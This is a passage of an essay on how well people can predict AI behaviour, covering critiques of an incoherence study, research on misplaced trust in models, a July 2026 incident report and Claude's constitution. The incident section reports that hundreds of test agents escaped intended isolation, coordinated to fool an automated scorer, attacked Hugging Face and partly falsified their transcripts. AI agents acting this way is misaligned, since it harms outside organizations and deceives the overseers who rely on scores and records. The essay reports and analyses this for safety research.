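RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a share of error doesn't measure how large the error is. The third system in the table above is almost perfect, but it counts as completely incoherent. By the same measure, a superintelligence that achieved its goals nearly every time could count as more incoherent than a person. RobertM also disputes the results for model size. In the Gemma 3 models, which the study also tested, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The small networks in the surface experiment failed because they lacked ability, so their consistent errors don't show what a system with a bad goal would do.

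Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that more intelligent systems did show more incoherence in two of its three settings. One of those settings was a survey in which separate groups of people ranked machines, animals, people and organizations by intelligence and by coherence. RobertM considers the survey unserious as evidence about AI. Sohl-Dickstein called the overall relationship between intelligence and incoherence complex, and based his argument on task length, whose link to incoherence he considers extremely robust. In another reply written on their behalf, the study's authors accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for how consistent a model's errors are from one attempt to the next, and they revised the blog post that accompanied the study.

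The link with length has critics too. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments also fit explanations other than the paper's. Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but an attempt may still run long because it went wrong early, in which case the confusion would cause the length. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

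The finding about length is still good evidence for forecasters, because long attempts are less predictable whichever causes the other. The finding about size is too mixed to extrapolate to superintelligence. Neither finding shows whether a model's values or reasoning are alien. A system that always underestimates waits on Sundays makes a systematic error, but it may just have a false belief about Sundays. Scattered errors aren't evidence of an alien mind either, since people are also inconsistent.

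### Where people expect models to fail

Even consistent errors will surprise people who expect them somewhere else. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's right and wrong answers to judge where else it will succeed. They collected 19,000 of these judgments across 79 tasks and found them regular enough for a program to predict. But the judgments didn't match the models' actual strengths well, and where mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them.

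A more capable model can give the people who rely on it more wrong answers. Suppose people watch a weak model fail often, so they trust it with only the 20 easiest of 100 questions, and it gets 19 right. They then see a strong model answer a difficult legal question and trust it with all 100, of which it gets 85 right. The strong model would score higher on an exam, but people who rely on it get 15 wrong answers instead of one.

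Also in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger models with more training from human feedback answered more questions correctly but still failed on some that people found easy. Users could not trust the models completely even on the easiest questions. These models also declined fewer questions than earlier ones and gave more wrong answers that sounded sensible. People who checked the answers often missed the errors. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often models were right, and that longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

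Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, and the newer models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. But people may still not know where the remaining mistakes will be. Users of a model that rarely fails have few chances to learn where it fails, and its successes encourage them to trust it with more.

None of these studies shows that the models reason in an alien way. People also misjudge one another's abilities, for example by assuming that a brilliant surgeon can manage a department. But we would expect the mismatch if the models did reason in an alien way, because people generalize from a model's successes as they would from a person's.

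### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which Pachocki called a failure of generalization, is a rare case in which outsiders could study an AI's motives in detail. OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks, each of which required an agent to retrieve a piece of data to prove it had broken into a test system. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

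Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

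Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the test. They tried to get a passing score anyway, and cooperated to find a general way to fool the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Knowing the agents' goal would not have been enough to predict this. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they worked out how to produce the required proof for any task, and submitting it would apparently have earned them a pass. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any proof they had obtained in an unintended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had built no such check. A forecaster who knew both the goal and the real scoring rules would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop, but they went on for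 days because they believed the check existed.

The reasoning in the records is easy to follow. One agent that assigned work to many others complained of "too many duplicate efforts", as a human project manager might. Some of the agents' conduct is harder to explain if they only wanted to pass their tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. At least one agent refused to take part. It judged the activity malicious, according to an excerpt in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong.

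The agents' goal was fairly familiar, since students also cheat to pass exams. But few students would attack an outside company for a clue about how the examiner marks, and the agents did so even though they recognized that this was outside their task. If that reflects their values, the strange part is how much weight they gave to passing compared with everything else. The records aren't enough to determine whether they wanted to pass for its own sake.

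The incident also fits Hägele and colleagues' exception better than their main conclusion. Hundreds of agents worked toward a common aim for days, which is very unlike scattered error. In this test, the scorer rewarded something different from what OpenAI intended. A single incident can't show how often this happens, but this one shows that today's agents can keep a shared purpose long enough to do real damage.

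The evidence about motives has weaknesses. The agents studied how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of those the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. Some messages and activity were missing from the data. The investigators had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say the report notes any removal that matters to their conclusions. The main finding about motive still seems fairly secure, because it rests on the agents' actions and their messages to one another as well as on their private reasoning.

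The attack was much harder to predict than to explain afterward. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents and evidently did not expect them to organize themselves. One of the investigators titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems would try to cheat their tests, and anyone who took convergent instrumental reasons seriously could have guessed that the agents would seek information about whatever decided their scores. That guess would have been right about the kind of behavior, but nobody could have used it to predict when it would happen, on what scale or to which company.

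To predict what the next model will do, people would also have to know why these agents came to pursue a pass so strongly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that such an investigation should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether it appeared suddenly. Identifying an agent's motive from its records doesn't answer these questions about how the motive developed.

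### Making AI easier to predict

If people are best at predicting minds like their own, developers have a reason to make AI human-like. Everyone has a lifetime of practice with human minds and almost none with any other kind that can plan. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, goes some way in this direction. It uses words normally reserved for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", for two reasons. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because Claude learned from human text, and it thinks encouraging certain human-like qualities "may be actively desirable". It also believes a stable identity will make Claude's behavior more predictable.

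Elsewhere, Anthropic accepts a loss of predictability because it generally prefers to give Claude good values and judgment instead of strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more transparent and make violations easier to spot, but one of its reasons for preferring judgment is that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help to people in distress, even when that wouldn't help them, its responses in those conversations would be easy to predict. But it might also come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, which would make its behavior in many other conversations harder to predict.

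In Claude's constitution, Anthropic makes two requests that would help forecasters directly. It asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks people are watching, which would make extrapolation from tests more reliable, and to predict its own behavior accurately when asked. The company acknowledges that training may not achieve all this, and that Claude's reports about itself may not reflect what is happening inside it.

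The constitution also calls Claude a new kind of entity, "humanlike in many ways" but not human. It can lack lasting memory, and many copies of it can run at once. People's experience with one another is a poor guide to how such features affect behavior. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face illustrate the problem, though they were not Claude. Most people can imagine being tempted to cheat on a test, but hardly any can imagine taking it as one of a thousand near-identical candidates who find one another halfway through.

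A familiar manner can also make people too confident. People saw understanding in ELIZA, which had none, and a model that speaks warmly and gives sensible reasons invites much more trust. That trust may be justified in situations where people have already seen the model act, but *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* warns against extending it to more powerful systems. Claude and people may agree about what is good in the world today, but that gives little assurance about what a future Claude would choose if it searched very hard for improvements.

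A harder search makes this worse, as the hospital example shows. Suppose the AI's concept of good care matches the nurses' on every timetable they have ever used. If the AI compares a dozen ordinary timetables, the nurses will probably like the one it ranks highest. If it searches a billion strange ones for the highest score, it is much more likely to pick one that scores well because its concept differs from theirs. The AI could present that timetable in the same kind, reasonable tone as its earlier proposals, so its tone would not warn the nurses.
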